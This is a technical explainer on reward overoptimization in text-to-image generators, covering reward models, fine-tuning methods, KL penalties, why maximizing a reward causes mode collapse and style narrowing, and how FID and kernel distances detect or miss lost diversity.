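# Diversity and distribution metrics as signs of reward overoptimization in image generators

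## Why can an image generator's reward score rise while its output gets worse?

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Developers first train a base model on a very large collection of captioned images. Many then train it further to raise a score, the reward, that another program gives to each picture it produces. This second stage is called reward fine-tuning. The score generally rises, and for a while the pictures look better too. With enough further training, however, the pictures tend to become alike. Different random starting points give nearly the same composition, and the same face or golden light appears under unrelated prompts. The score need not fall when this happens, because the program scores each picture separately. Researchers therefore also use metrics computed on whole sets of images, and it matters in practice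 whether those metrics show the loss of variety before human raters notice it.

### From random noise to an image

Most current generators are diffusion models or flow-matching models, and both work by removing noise. To train a diffusion model, developers mix random noise into a clean image in a known proportion and have the network predict the noise. Generation then starts from pure noise. The network predicts the noise in it, the sampler removes part of that, and the cycle repeats; Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, used 50 such steps. A flow-matching model uses a straight-line mixture,

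xₜ = (1 − t) x₀ + t ε,

where x₀ is the image, ε is the noise and t runs from 0 to 1. Here the network learns the velocity ε − x₀, the direction in which the mixture moves as t grows, and the sampler follows that direction backwards from t = 1 to t = 0. In both designs the prompt enters as an extra input at every step.

The random seed is the number that starts the random number generator, so it fixes the initial noise. With a deterministic sampler, the prompt and seed fully determine the picture. If the prompt is "a dog" and the seed changes, a healthy base model produces a different dog in a different pose and setting. *ImageReFL* (Sorokin, Nakhodnov and colleagues, 2025) notes that composition and human pose are mostly settled in the early denoising steps, and later steps add local detail.

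An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a neural network called an encoder produces to represent an image. Images that are alike in the ways the encoder has learned to represent have embeddings that are close together. CLIP, an encoder trained on images and their captions, also produces embeddings for text, and a caption's embedding is close to those of the images it fits. Many rewards add a small component to such an encoder, and the metrics for sets of images also mostly compare embeddings. Such rewards and metrics therefore can't detect a difference between two images that doesn't change the embedding.

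### The rewards

What developers want is a picture that people like and that fits the prompt. What they can compute millions of times is a proxy reward, a stand-in for that judgement. One common kind is a network that predicts human choices. For ImageReward, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, had trained annotators rank several images for the same prompt, which gave 136,892 comparisons over 8,878 prompts. The network f takes a prompt and an image and returns one number. Training minimises

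−log σ(f(better image) − f(worse image)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

If the better image scores one point higher, σ is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31; if it scores one point lower, σ is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. On test prompts, the finished model agreed with the human choice in 65% of comparisons, about as often as annotators agreed with each other.

PickScore and HPS v2 serve the same purpose but were trained on different data. In the web app behind PickScore, described in *Pick-a-Pic* (2023), a user writes a prompt, receives two images and chooses one, and then a new image replaces the rejected one. The data for HPS v2, described in *Human Preference Score v2* (2023), consists of comparisons among images from nine generators and the COCO Captions dataset. *HPSv3* (2025), which presents a later version, reports that this collection contains 798,000 choices over 434,000 images. According to Clark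 and colleagues, both scorers are fine-tuned from the same encoder, OpenCLIP-H. This matters when researchers use one scorer to check training on the other.

The LAION aesthetic predictor is simpler. In *LAION-Aesthetics*, Schuhmann (2022) trained lightweight models to predict how people answered the question "How much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to 10?" The only input is the image's CLIP embedding. As *ReNO* (2024) stresses, the score doesn't depend on the prompt, so an attractive painting of a castle gets the same high score even if the user asked for a fish.

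Rule-based rewards check a single verifiable property. *GenEval* (Ghosh, 2023) introduced a benchmark that runs an object detector over the image and tests which objects are present, how many, where, and in what colour. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) turned it into a training reward. For counting, the reward is 1 − |N_gen − N_ref|/N_ref, so an image with three giraffes scores 1 − 1/4 = 0.75 if the prompt asked for four. For rendered text, *Flow-GRPO* reads the image with optical character recognition and gives a reward of max(0, 1 − E/L), where E is the number of character edits needed to correct the text and L is the length of the target. A ten-letter sign with one wrong letter scores 0.9.

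*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) observes that learned preference models are accurate only on images like those in their training data, while rule-based rewards ignore everything except the property they test. For example, a reward that checks spelling can give a high score to an ugly, noisy picture of a correctly spelled sign.

### Two ways to train on a reward

Policy-gradient methods need only the number that the reward returns. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, treat denoising as a chain of decisions in which every step draws the next, slightly cleaner image from a Gaussian distribution. The probability of each step is then easy to compute, and their method, DDPO, makes the steps that led to high-reward images more likely. Flow models are random only in their initial noise, so Liu and colleagues add randomness at each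 step without changing the overall distribution of images. Their method, Flow-GRPO, generates a group of images for one prompt and weights each image by its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Four images with rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 get weights of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Training pushes the generator towards the last two and away from the others.

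The alternative is to backpropagate through the reward. If the reward is a differentiable network, its gradient shows how to change each pixel to raise the score, and the chain rule converts this into changes to the generator's weights. Doing this through all the denoising steps takes a lot of computation. ReFL (Xu and colleagues) stops at a randomly chosen late step, between 30 and 40 of 40, predicts the finished image, and passes the gradient through that step only. DRaFT (Clark and colleagues) runs the sampler to the end and passes the gradient through all the steps or just the last few. Using only the last step gave the most improvement for the computation used. DRaFT maximised the LAION score more than 200 times faster than DDPO, but the images improved at first and then collapsed into very similar high-scoring ones.

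With either approach, developers can add a KL penalty, which subtracts more from the reward the further the fine-tuned model's distribution of images moves from the base model's. It is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. A coefficient sets the penalty's weight relative to the reward. In practice, the code compares the two networks' predictions on the same noisy image and penalises the squared difference. Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, object that this acts on the route from noise to image, so it can penalise a change of route even when the finished images stay the same. Another objection, from He and colleagues, is that the base model is usually not very good at the task, and a penalty for moving away from it slows learning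 and discourages new solutions.

### Past the peak

Overoptimization means raising the proxy reward past the point where it still improves what people want. The classic measurement comes from language models. Human labels are expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a large "gold" reward model play the part of the human. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, optimised a language model against a proxy, and watched both scores. The gold score rose and then fell, and a gap opened between it and the proxy score. For reinforcement learning they fitted the gold score with

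R(d) = d (α − β log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and α and β depend on the reward model. To see the shape, take invented values α = 1 and β = 0.5. The gold score peaks at d ≈ 2.7 with a gain of about 1.36, and it is back at its starting level by d ≈ 7.4. Everything beyond 2.7 is overoptimization, although between 2.7 and 7.4 the model is still better than before training. He and colleagues set a stricter test for what they call reward hacking, under which a model that maximises the proxy must end up worse than the base model on the true reward.

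How far a model can safely be optimized against a proxy reward depends on the data behind the proxy. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), which also studies language models, finds that the useful KL budget grows with the logarithm of the number of human comparisons. Ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats of divergence.

The benefit of the KL penalty is less clear. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, it acted like early stopping and did not improve the gold score at a given KL distance, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. Liu and colleagues report a different result for image generators. With a well-chosen penalty, their model kept its image quality and reached about the same proxy reward as without one, but training took longer.

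### The check with held-out rewards

Image researchers rarely have a gold model, so they usually substitute a held-out reward, which is a scorer that wasn't used in training. For example, Clark and colleagues trained on HPS v2 and tested on PickScore to compare remedies for overfitting. Scaling down the weights that fine-tuning had added, which blends the new model with the base model, worked better than early stopping or a KL penalty. But the two scorers share an encoder and a similar kind of training data, so they probably share some errors too, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than it looks.

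In a broader check, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on three rewards, with and without a KL penalty, and scored the results on DrawBench, a varied set of prompts. In the table, DeQA is an image-quality scorer and UnifiedReward is another learned preference model.

| Training reward | Proxy reward, before → after | LAION aesthetic | DeQA | ImageReward | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
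| none (base model) | – | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 | 3.33 |
| GenEval, no KL | 0.63 → 0.95 | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 | 2.94 |
| GenEval, with KL | 0.63 → 0.95 | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 | 3.51 |
| OCR, no KL | 0.59 → 0.93 | 5.13 | 3.66 | 0.58 | 3.15 |
| OCR, with KL | 0.59 → 0.92 | 5.32 | 4.06 | 0.95 | 3.42 |
| PickScore, no KL | 21.72 → 23.41 | 6.15 | 4.16 | 1.24 | 3.57 |
| PickScore, with KL | 21.72 → 23.31 | 5.92 | 4.22 | 1.28 | 3.66 |

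For GenEval and OCR, the held-out scores reveal the overoptimization. Without the penalty, the proxy score rises sharply while all four held-out scores drop below the base model's. But the held-out scores don't reveal the loss of diversity in the PickScore run without a penalty. All four went up, to levels close to those of the run with the penalty, even though the outputs had converged on a single style and different seeds gave nearly identical pictures.

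Liu and colleagues suggest that quality held up because PickScore overlaps with the scorers they used for the check. That may be so, but a less similar scorer would not have measured diversity either. Suppose one generator answers the prompt "a dog" with the same good photograph for 64 different seeds, and another answers with 64 different photographs, all equally good. If every picture scores 0.9, both generators have the same mean and the same histogram of scores. No scorer that rates one image at a time, whether a model or a person, would penalize the first generator for repeating itself.

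Passaro and colleagues describe expected reward as linear in the model's distribution. If image i appears with probability pᵢ and has reward rᵢ, the expected reward is the sum of pᵢrᵢ, and no term in that sum compares one image with another. When all the rewards equal r, the sum is r whatever the probabilities are. When the rewards differ slightly, maximising the sum favours repetition. A per-image score can still reveal a collapse indirectly if the repeated picture is bad or fits the prompt poorly, but not if the picture is good. Sorokin and colleagues therefore use a score for the match between text and image only as a supplementary sign of lost diversity.

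### Variety within a prompt and across prompts

Measuring diversity requires specifying which images to compare. In a grid of images with eight prompts as rows and eight seeds as columns, within-prompt diversity is how much the images in the same row differ, where only the seed changes. Across-prompt diversity is how much the images differ over the whole grid.

Mode collapse, the loss of whole kinds of output, shows up within the rows of the grid, where all the images share a prompt. The dogs all look the same, and so do the teapots, but a dog still looks nothing like a teapot. A measurement that pools all 64 images can therefore miss the collapse almost entirely. Only 224 of the grid's 2,016 pairs of images, or 11%, lie within a row, and with 100 prompts and eight seeds the share is below 1%. Even if all the images in each row became identical, the average distance over all pairs would hardly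 change.

Style narrowing is convergence on one look across different prompts. Images for the same prompt can still vary, so the dogs differ in breed and pose and the teapots in shape, but all of them share the same light and finish. When Sorokin and colleagues trained with ReFL on a version of HPS, similar faces and the same localised spots of light began to appear across prompts. Black and colleagues found that training on the LAION score shifted a model's output from naturalistic images to artistic drawings. Some users would welcome that change, but a style change becomes a defect once the prompt can no longer undo it. In examples from Clark and colleagues, models fine-tuned on human preferences produced detailed images even for prompts that asked for a simple drawing.

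## Why does maximising a reward make images more alike?

When developers add a KL penalty to reward fine-tuning, a few lines of algebra give the distribution of images that training aims for. For a given prompt, let p_base(x) be the probability that the base model produces image x, p(x) the probability that the fine-tuned model produces it, and r(x) the image's reward. Training tries to maximise

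J(p) = Σ p(x) r(x) − β Σ p(x) log(p(x)/p_base(x)),

where both sums run over all possible images. The first sum is the expected reward. The second is the KL divergence of the fine-tuned model from the base model, and the coefficient β, a positive number, sets the cost of each unit of divergence.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, write out the solution line by line. Define a new distribution

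p*(x) = p_base(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of p_base(x) exp(r(x)/β) over all images, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r(x) and substituting the result into J gives

J(p) = β log Z − β KL(p ‖ p*).

The first term doesn't depend on p. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same. J is therefore largest when p equals p*.

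This p* is an exponential tilt of the base model. Each image keeps its base probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. An image that the base model never produces stays at zero however high its reward. Adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing, and doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. For two images a and b, Z cancels, so

p*(a)/p*(b) = [p_base(a)/p_base(b)] × exp((r(a) − r(b))/β).

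### An example with four styles

Suppose the base model draws a teapot in four equally likely styles, with rewards of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and every picture in a style gets the same reward. At β = 0.1, the factors exp(r/β) are 1, 2.72, 7.39 and 20.09. They add up to 31.19, so the style with the highest reward has a probability of 20.09/31.19, or 64%. The effective number of styles is the exponential of the entropy, exp(−Σ p log p), which is 4 when four styles are equally likely and 1 when only one is left.

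| β | Reward 0 | Reward 0.1 | Reward 0.2 | Reward 0.3 | Effective number of styles | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| base model | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 4.00 | 0.150 |
| 1 | 21% | 24% | 26% | 29% | 3.98 | 0.162 |
| 0.1 | 3% | 9% | 24% | 64% | 2.58 | 0.249 |
| 0.02 | 0.00003% | 0.005% | 0.7% | 99.3% | 1.04 | 0.299 |

The last part of the gain in reward comes with the greatest loss of variety per point. Going from the base model to β = 0.1 raises the mean reward by 0.10 and reduces the number of effective styles by 1.4. Going on to β = 0.02 raises the reward by only another 0.05 and removes 1.5 more styles, about twice the loss for each point of reward.

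Pictures within a style get different rewards, so the factor for the whole style is the average of exp(r/β) over its pictures. At small β, that average depends mainly on the few pictures with the highest rewards. A style with mostly ordinary pictures and a few that score very high can therefore get a larger factor than a style whose pictures are all good.

### Without a penalty

As β approaches zero, the probability of any lower-scoring image relative to the best one also approaches zero. If a single image has the highest reward and the base model can produce it, all the probability ends up on that image, a distribution known as a Dirac delta.

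In *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) prove a corresponding theorem for training with no penalty, which they call the "inevitability of reward hacking". The distribution that maximises expected reward puts all its probability on the highest-scoring image for the prompt. If a model gives some probability to an image that scores 0.2 when another image scores 0.3, moving one percentage point of probability to the higher-scoring image raises the expected reward by 0.001, so the model wasn't at the optimum. If several images tie for the top score, any mixture of them is optimal.

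The proof assumes that the model can represent any distribution, which a real network cannot do, and it describes the optimum, which a real training run may never reach. It also assumes that the reward is not flat at its maximum. If many different pictures shared the highest reward, the model could still produce varied images. But the proof makes no assumptions about the training algorithm or the quality of the reward, so it holds even for a perfect reward.

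Clark and colleagues suspected that defects in existing rewards caused the collapse, so they tried dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the reward network. The images still collapsed with more than 95% of the network switched off. Jena and colleagues later pointed out that the average over all the random switchings is also a fixed score for each image and has its own maximum, which explains why dropout didn't prevent the collapse.

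The theorem proves only a loss of variety, which is less than its name suggests. Under the stricter definition of reward hacking from He and colleagues, the model must end up worse than the base model on the true reward. A generator that always returned the best possible picture of a dog would fit the theorem but would not count as reward hacking. The theorem also applies to each prompt separately, so it predicts mode collapse, but style narrowing follows only if the reward favours the same look for many prompts, as happens with reward models that give glossy images high scores.

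Real training runs do not reduce the output to a single image, but they move in that direction. Jena and colleagues fine-tuned with LoRA, which freezes the base model's weights and trains a small number of added ones. This let the model reach far fewer distributions than the proof allows, yet it still collapsed severely. After training on PickScore, Stable Diffusion XL generated an astronaut on a rainbow unicorn from six seeds, with nearly the same pose and background each time.

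Barceló, Alcázar and Tobar (2024), in *Avoiding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models Fine-Tuned with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a face generator with DDPO on the LAION aesthetic score and compared 1,000 images from before and after training, made from the same seed. The mean score rose from 5.11 to 5.58, and in a two-dimensional plot of CLIP embeddings the new images clustered around the base model's highest-scoring image, as the theory predicts. The plot slightly overstates the similarity, though. The LAION score is computed from the CLIP embedding alone, so images with similarly high scores may lie close together in the plot even if they look less alike to a person.

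### Does the penalty prevent collapse?

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that adding a KL penalty often doesn't help, because the penalised objective has a narrow optimum at common settings. If so, better optimisation or more computing power would only bring the model closer to collapse. Their argument rests on the ratio between the probabilities of two outputs at that optimum, which depends on how the outputs compare in reward and in probability under the base model.

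When the base model produces two outputs equally often, their relative likelihood after training depends only on the reward gap, for a given β. With a gap of 0.1 and β = 0.001, a value described as commonly used, the higher-reward output becomes e¹⁰⁰ (more than 10⁴³) times as likely as the other, which would practically never be sampled.

When two outputs have equal rewards, the exponential factor is 1, so the ratio of their probabilities is the same as in the base model, whatever β is. Suppose the base model produces nine photographs of a correctly spelled sign for every drawing of one, and a spelling reward gives both the maximum score. Lowering β removes misspelled signs, but the optimum still has nine photographs of correctly spelled signs for every drawing.

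When two outputs differ in both reward and base probability, one value of β makes them equally likely. GX-Chen and colleagues test this in a small simulation with two good outcomes. One has a reward of 0.75 and a log probability of −4.05 under the base model, and the other has a reward of 1.0 and a log probability of −5.95. They should be equally likely at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. As predicted, the trained model preferred the more common outcome at β = 0.15 and the higher-reward one at β = 0.10. Some settings therefore have a varied optimum, so the paper's title is stronger than its result. The optimum is narrow when β is low, or when the base model strongly favours one of several equally good answers.

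*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to reach an apparently opposite conclusion, that the penalty prevents mode collapse. It proves that if the base model gives every output some probability, so does the penalised optimum. Both results are correct, but a nonzero probability doesn't guarantee that a style will appear in a sample of eight images, or even eight thousand. In the four-style example at β = 0.02, a user would have to generate about 3.3 million teapots to expect one in the lowest-scoring style.

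GX-Chen et al. ran their larger experiments on language and chemistry models. Whether their argument carries over to image generators depends partly on the size of β used to train them. He et al., who apply the same ratio to images, trained on a counting task with β values of 0.01 and 0.04. For a reward gap of 0.1, the formula gives a ratio of about 22,000 when β is 0.01, which is practically a collapse, and about 12 when β is 0.04, which is a moderate narrowing.

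However, the code penalises differences between the two networks' predictions during denoising, so its β isn't quite the β in the formula. Passaro and colleagues explain that, with suitable weights on the steps, this penalty equals the KL divergence between whole paths from noise to image. The divergence between paths is only an upper bound on the divergence between the finished images.

Jena and colleagues tried eight penalty coefficients, from 0.1 to 50, on two related generators. Stable Diffusion XL gave good images at 10, while the smaller Stable Diffusion 1.4 did best at 0.1 and broke down at the values that suited the larger model. According to the formula, a larger coefficient should only bring the model closer to the base model, and the base model worked fine. The breakdown must therefore come from the training procedure, so the formula can't predict it.

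### What the training process adds

Rule-based rewards are a good test of how much of the loss of diversity the optimum explains, because many images tie for the top score. If the prompt asks for four giraffes, every image with four giraffes gets a reward of 1. Under the formula, the correct images keep the proportions they had in the base model, so their variety should survive. But He and colleagues measured a clear fall in diversity after training on GenEval without a penalty. Part of that fall presumably comes from losing the incorrect images. With no penalty, any mixture of correct images is optimal, so any further collapse must come from the training process.

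He and colleagues also show the problem in a toy experiment where the outputs are points instead of images, so one plot can show the whole distribution. They trained a small three-layer network as a diffusion model on a mixture of Gaussian clusters, then fine-tuned it with DDPO on a reward that was high in several separate clusters. With a large β, the model stayed so close to its starting distribution that the reward did not rise. With a small β, the reward rose but the model collapsed severely. The base model gave the central high-reward cluster only a tenth of the density of the others. The fine-tuned model reached that cluster only when the researchers gave extra weight to good samples that were unlike the rest of their group.

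The toy experiment shows that a penalty weak enough to let the reward rise can also be too weak to preserve variety. Some intermediate β might still have done better, since GX-Chen and colleagues found such values in their own simulation. The neglect of the central cluster fits the rule that when rewards are equal, a rare good output stays rare.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a feedback loop that could produce a collapse even among tied outputs. They consider a model that chooses from a list of outcomes, with one adjustable number for each. If p_i is the probability of outcome i, and its advantage a_i is its reward minus the current mean reward, then training without a penalty changes the ratio of two outcomes at the rate

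d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j.

Each outcome's update is its probability multiplied by its advantage, which is its reward minus the mean reward. When two outcomes have the same advantage, the more common one therefore gets the larger update. Suppose composition A has a probability of 30% and composition B 20%, both with a reward of 1, and the remaining 50% are wrong images with a reward of 0. The mean reward is 0.5, so both compositions have an advantage of 0.5. The update is 0.15 for A and 0.10 for B, so A's lead over B grows even though they are equally good.

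In this example, as the wrong images disappear, the mean reward approaches 1, both advantages shrink, and the drift slows. There would be no drift if every image already had the same reward. The equation therefore supports a weaker conclusion here than that of Sinha and colleagues, who conclude that the ratio grows exponentially and that collapse is unavoidable.

Their simplest experiment supports the loop. On a two-dimensional grid with four equally rewarding regions, GRPO, the group-based method that Flow-GRPO adapts to images, put most of its probability on one region. Dividing each reward by how often its outcome had appeared in the group restored probability to all four. They also tested language and molecule models, but not image generators, whose weights affect all images at once rather than one outcome at a time.

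A KL penalty should counteract such a loop, but it works only on images that the model still produces. Liu, Li and colleagues show that this is because the gradient is an average over the current model's own samples. If a style made up 25% of the base model's images and has fallen to one in 10,000, then at β = 0.1 the penalty gives that style a bonus of −0.1 × log(0.0001/0.25), or about 0.78. This more than offsets a reward that is 0.3 lower, so the model would recover the style if it generated examples of it. But a group of 24 images, the size He and colleagues use, has only about a 0.24% chance of including even one example, so most updates include no images that would receive the bonus.

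### Dividing by almost nothing

Another cause is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. He et al. observe that reward models often give nearly equal scores to comparable images for the same prompt. The standard deviation is then close to zero, so dividing by it greatly enlarges the small differences between scores.

Four images with rewards of 0.800, 0.801, 0.802 and 0.803 get the same weights as four with rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Training therefore favours the highest-scoring image over the lowest equally strongly in both groups, although the gap of 0.003 in the first group is almost certainly noise. Under the loss used to train ImageReward, a gap that small means a person would choose the higher-scoring image 50.1% of the time.

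The division also weakens the KL penalty. For a single update, dividing the reward term by a standard deviation σ has the same effect as leaving the reward alone and multiplying β by σ. With β = 0.04, the group with widely spaced rewards trains as if β were about 0.009, and the group with nearly equal ones as if it were about 0.00004. If the base model produces two images equally often and their rewards differ by 0.003, the exponential tilt makes the better-scoring one about 1.4 times as likely as the other at the larger β, and more than 10²⁹ times as likely at the smaller. The effect probably reinforces itself, because images that have become more alike also tend to get more similar rewards, which reduces σ further.

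As a remedy, He and colleagues propose leaving out the division, so that small differences produce small updates. In their benchmark runs, this reduced the damage but did not remove it, as one would expect if the scaling is only one of several causes.

### When is narrowing a fault?

Reward fine-tuning should remove some variety. A base model asked for four giraffes may draw three, five or six, and a model that always draws four is less diverse but better. Removing misspelled signs and malformed hands also makes images both less varied and better. A fall in a diversity metric is evidence of overoptimization only if people value the variety that was lost, which the metric alone can't show.

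Preference rewards are harder to judge than rewards for counting, because people disagree. Suppose a model trained with ImageReward's loss scored the four teapot styles. A gap of 0.3 between the top and bottom styles would then mean that 57% of people would choose the top one and 43% the bottom one. At β = 0.02, the fine-tuned model produces the bottom style about three times in ten million images. Little is lost if the 43% reflects careless clicks between pictures that people like equally, but if it reflects a stable taste, a large minority almost never gets the picture it would have chosen. A reward trained on pooled comparisons gives the same scores in both cases.

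Jena and colleagues noticed that training on preference rewards made images more cartoon-like, even when the prompt asked for a photo, and that this lowered the match between image and text. This is a fault even if variety has no value in itself, because the images follow the prompt less closely.

The right amount of variety is a choice, and proposals for a better target differ on it. Sinha and colleagues want each outcome's probability to be proportional to its reward, which would give the four styles 0%, 17%, 33% and 50%. GX-Chen and colleagues prefer to make all outputs above a quality threshold equally likely. With the threshold at 0.2, the two best styles would get about half each. The proportional rule is hard to apply to preference models, because their training fixes only the differences between scores. Adding 1 to every reward would leave people's predicted choices unchanged but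 make the four styles almost equally likely.

Passaro and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval and on text rendering, and added a reward term that acts on the distribution of finished images. The model reached the same peak reward as with a tuned KL penalty, with up to 29% more diversity. So at least that much of the narrowing was not needed for correct counts and spelling. Neither reward checks whether the additional images are attractive, so the result doesn't show whether users would want the extra variety.

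Jena and colleagues asked people to compare images from a fine-tuned model alone with images from their method, annealed importance guidance. In this method, the base model controls the early denoising steps, which settle the composition, and control shifts gradually to the fine-tuned model. Thirty-six participants cast more than 1,500 votes comparing sets of nine images for the same prompt. They judged the sets from the mixed method to be more diverse and of higher quality, with no loss in how well the images fit the prompt. This is good evidence that the fine-tuned model had narrowed further than quality required. It is weaker evidence that people value variety in itself, because the method also changes how each picture looks, and the participants may have been responding to that.

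## What does FID measure, and which images should it compare?

Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), the standard metric for judging a set of generated images, compares their embeddings with those of a reference set. It is zero if the two sets of embeddings have the same mean and covariance, and it grows as these diverge. FID can therefore rise when a generator keeps producing the same picture. How well it detects this repetition depends on the encoder, the number of images and the reference set.

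### From two sets of images to one number

*GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) introduced FID to evaluate generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older kind of generator. The best-known metric at the time, the Inception Score, used only generated images, with no comparison to real ones.

To compute FID, one passes every image in both sets through Inception-v3, a network trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet dataset. Its last pooling layer gives 2,048 numbers per image, called features. For each set, one then computes the mean μ of the features and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and how each pair of features varies together. The last step puts these into the formula

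FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½),

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The first term measures how far apart the two averages are, and the trace term measures how much the variation differs. Together they give the squared Fréchet distance between two Gaussian distributions with those means and covariances. It equals the smallest average squared distance over which one would have to move the points of one distribution to turn it into the other.

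With a single feature, the formula reduces to

FID = (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²,

where σ is the standard deviation, or spread. Suppose the base model's images serve as the reference and have a mean of 0 and a spread of 1. If fine-tuning shifts the mean to 0.5 and leaves the spread alone, the FID is 0.5² = 0.25. If fine-tuning leaves the mean alone and halves the spread, the FID is (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25. A generator that has moved to a new look with all its variety intact gets the same score as one that has lost half its spread. So does a generator whose spread has grown to 1.5. A complete collapse onto the average image scores 1, the same as a shift of the mean by 1 with no loss of variety.

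With more features, FID also depends on the covariances. Suppose two features, such as whether a dog is lying down and whether it is indoors, vary independently in the base model, each with a spread of 1. If fine-tuning keeps both spreads but gives the features a correlation of 0.8, so that the dogs lying down are nearly always indoors, the FID is about 0.42. Each feature still varies as much as before, but some combinations, such as dogs lying down outdoors, have become rare.

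Heusel and colleagues tested FID by damaging face photographs in six ways, including blur, noise, black rectangles and the replacement of some faces with ImageNet pictures. FID rose steadily with the amount of damage in every case. None of the tests simulated a generator collapsing onto a good picture, which makes the set less varied but leaves the individual images intact.

Reporting the two terms of the formula separately would distinguish a shifted mean from a changed spread without extra computation, but it wouldn't show whether the spread grew or shrank. Chen (2026) points out in *What FID Hides* that FID stays the same if the two sets are swapped, so it can't indicate which is more varied. Chen proposes a test, ZID, that adds a signed measure of spread. Chen tried it on the image generator DiT-XL/2 while varying the guidance, a sampling setting that trades variety for a closer fit to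 the requested class. The signed measure showed too much spread at low guidance and too little at high guidance. A simpler check is to compare Tr Σ₁ with Tr Σ₂, the total variance of each set.

### What the Inception features leave out

A single linear step turns the Inception features into the network's scores for the ImageNet classes, and ImageNet has no class for people or faces. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) mapped which parts of generated portraits affect FID most and found that they were mostly outside the face, on objects that ImageNet does include, such as seat belts, bow ties and mortarboards.

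Kynkäänniemi and colleagues then tried to lower FID without improving any image. They generated 250,000 faces with StyleGAN2 and searched for sampling weights that would bring the Inception features of the selected faces close to those of the real photographs. A sample of 50,000 faces drawn with these weights had an FID of 1.78, compared with 5.30 for a random sample. The weighted sample did not look clearly better, and its Fréchet distance was only 4.3% lower than the random sample's when computed with CLIP embeddings instead of Inception features. So about two thirds of the original FID reflected differences that hardly mattered to a viewer.

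A common symptom of overoptimization in reward fine-tuning is the same face appearing under many prompts. FID may respond weakly to this because it is more sensitive to bow ties than to faces. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues still consider FID dependable for following a single training run. They warn mainly about using it to compare models with different architectures or training methods.

Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, looked for a better encoder by comparing metrics with human judgements. They generated images with 41 models trained on four datasets. More than 1,000 paid participants judged whether individual images were real or generated, giving 207,000 responses in total. Diffusion models fooled people most often on three of the four datasets, yet GANs often had the better FID. This disagreement disappeared when Stein and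 colleagues replaced Inception-v3 with DINOv2, an encoder trained on a large image collection without class labels. Values of the resulting metric, FD-DINOv2, can't be compared with FIDs because DINOv2's features have a different scale.

The choice of encoder affected the rankings more than the choice of formula. With the same encoder, the Fréchet distance, its version corrected for sample size, and a kernel distance of the kind described below all ranked the models in almost the same order. However, participants judged realism one image at a time, so the experiment doesn't show that DINOv2 features match human judgements of variety. It also covered only models trained to imitate their dataset, where the goal is to look like a real photograph, while reward-tuned generators are often trained for a different goal.

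### The Gaussian assumption and kernel distances

FID compares only the means and covariances of image features. Heusel and colleagues chose these for practical reasons and treated the features as Gaussian because a Gaussian is the least specific distribution with a given mean and covariance. Real features may not be Gaussian, and two very different sets of images can have the same feature mean and covariance. Suppose a single feature of the base model's images follows a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while the fine-tuned model produces only two pictures, equally often, with feature values of −1 and +1. Both distributions have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the FID is 0 despite the loss of diversity.

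Chen constructed such a case with actual images by starting from noise and optimising 512 small images until their Inception mean and covariance approached those of ImageNet photographs. The images still looked like noise to a person, but their FID was 24.7, while 512 real photographs from outside the reference set scored 58.6. The real photographs did worse because a sample of 512 never has exactly the mean and covariance of its source, whereas the optimiser had matched them directly. Ordinary reward fine-tuning is unlikely to produce such a match by accident, so this mainly matters if FID itself becomes a training target.

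Kernel distances avoid the Gaussian assumption by comparing images in pairs. Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, uses a function k, the kernel, that gives the similarity of two embeddings:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)].

Here x and x′ are independent images from one set, y and y′ are independent images from the other, and E is the average over all such draws. If the two sets have the same distribution, an image is as similar on average to images from the other set as to those from its own, so the result is zero.

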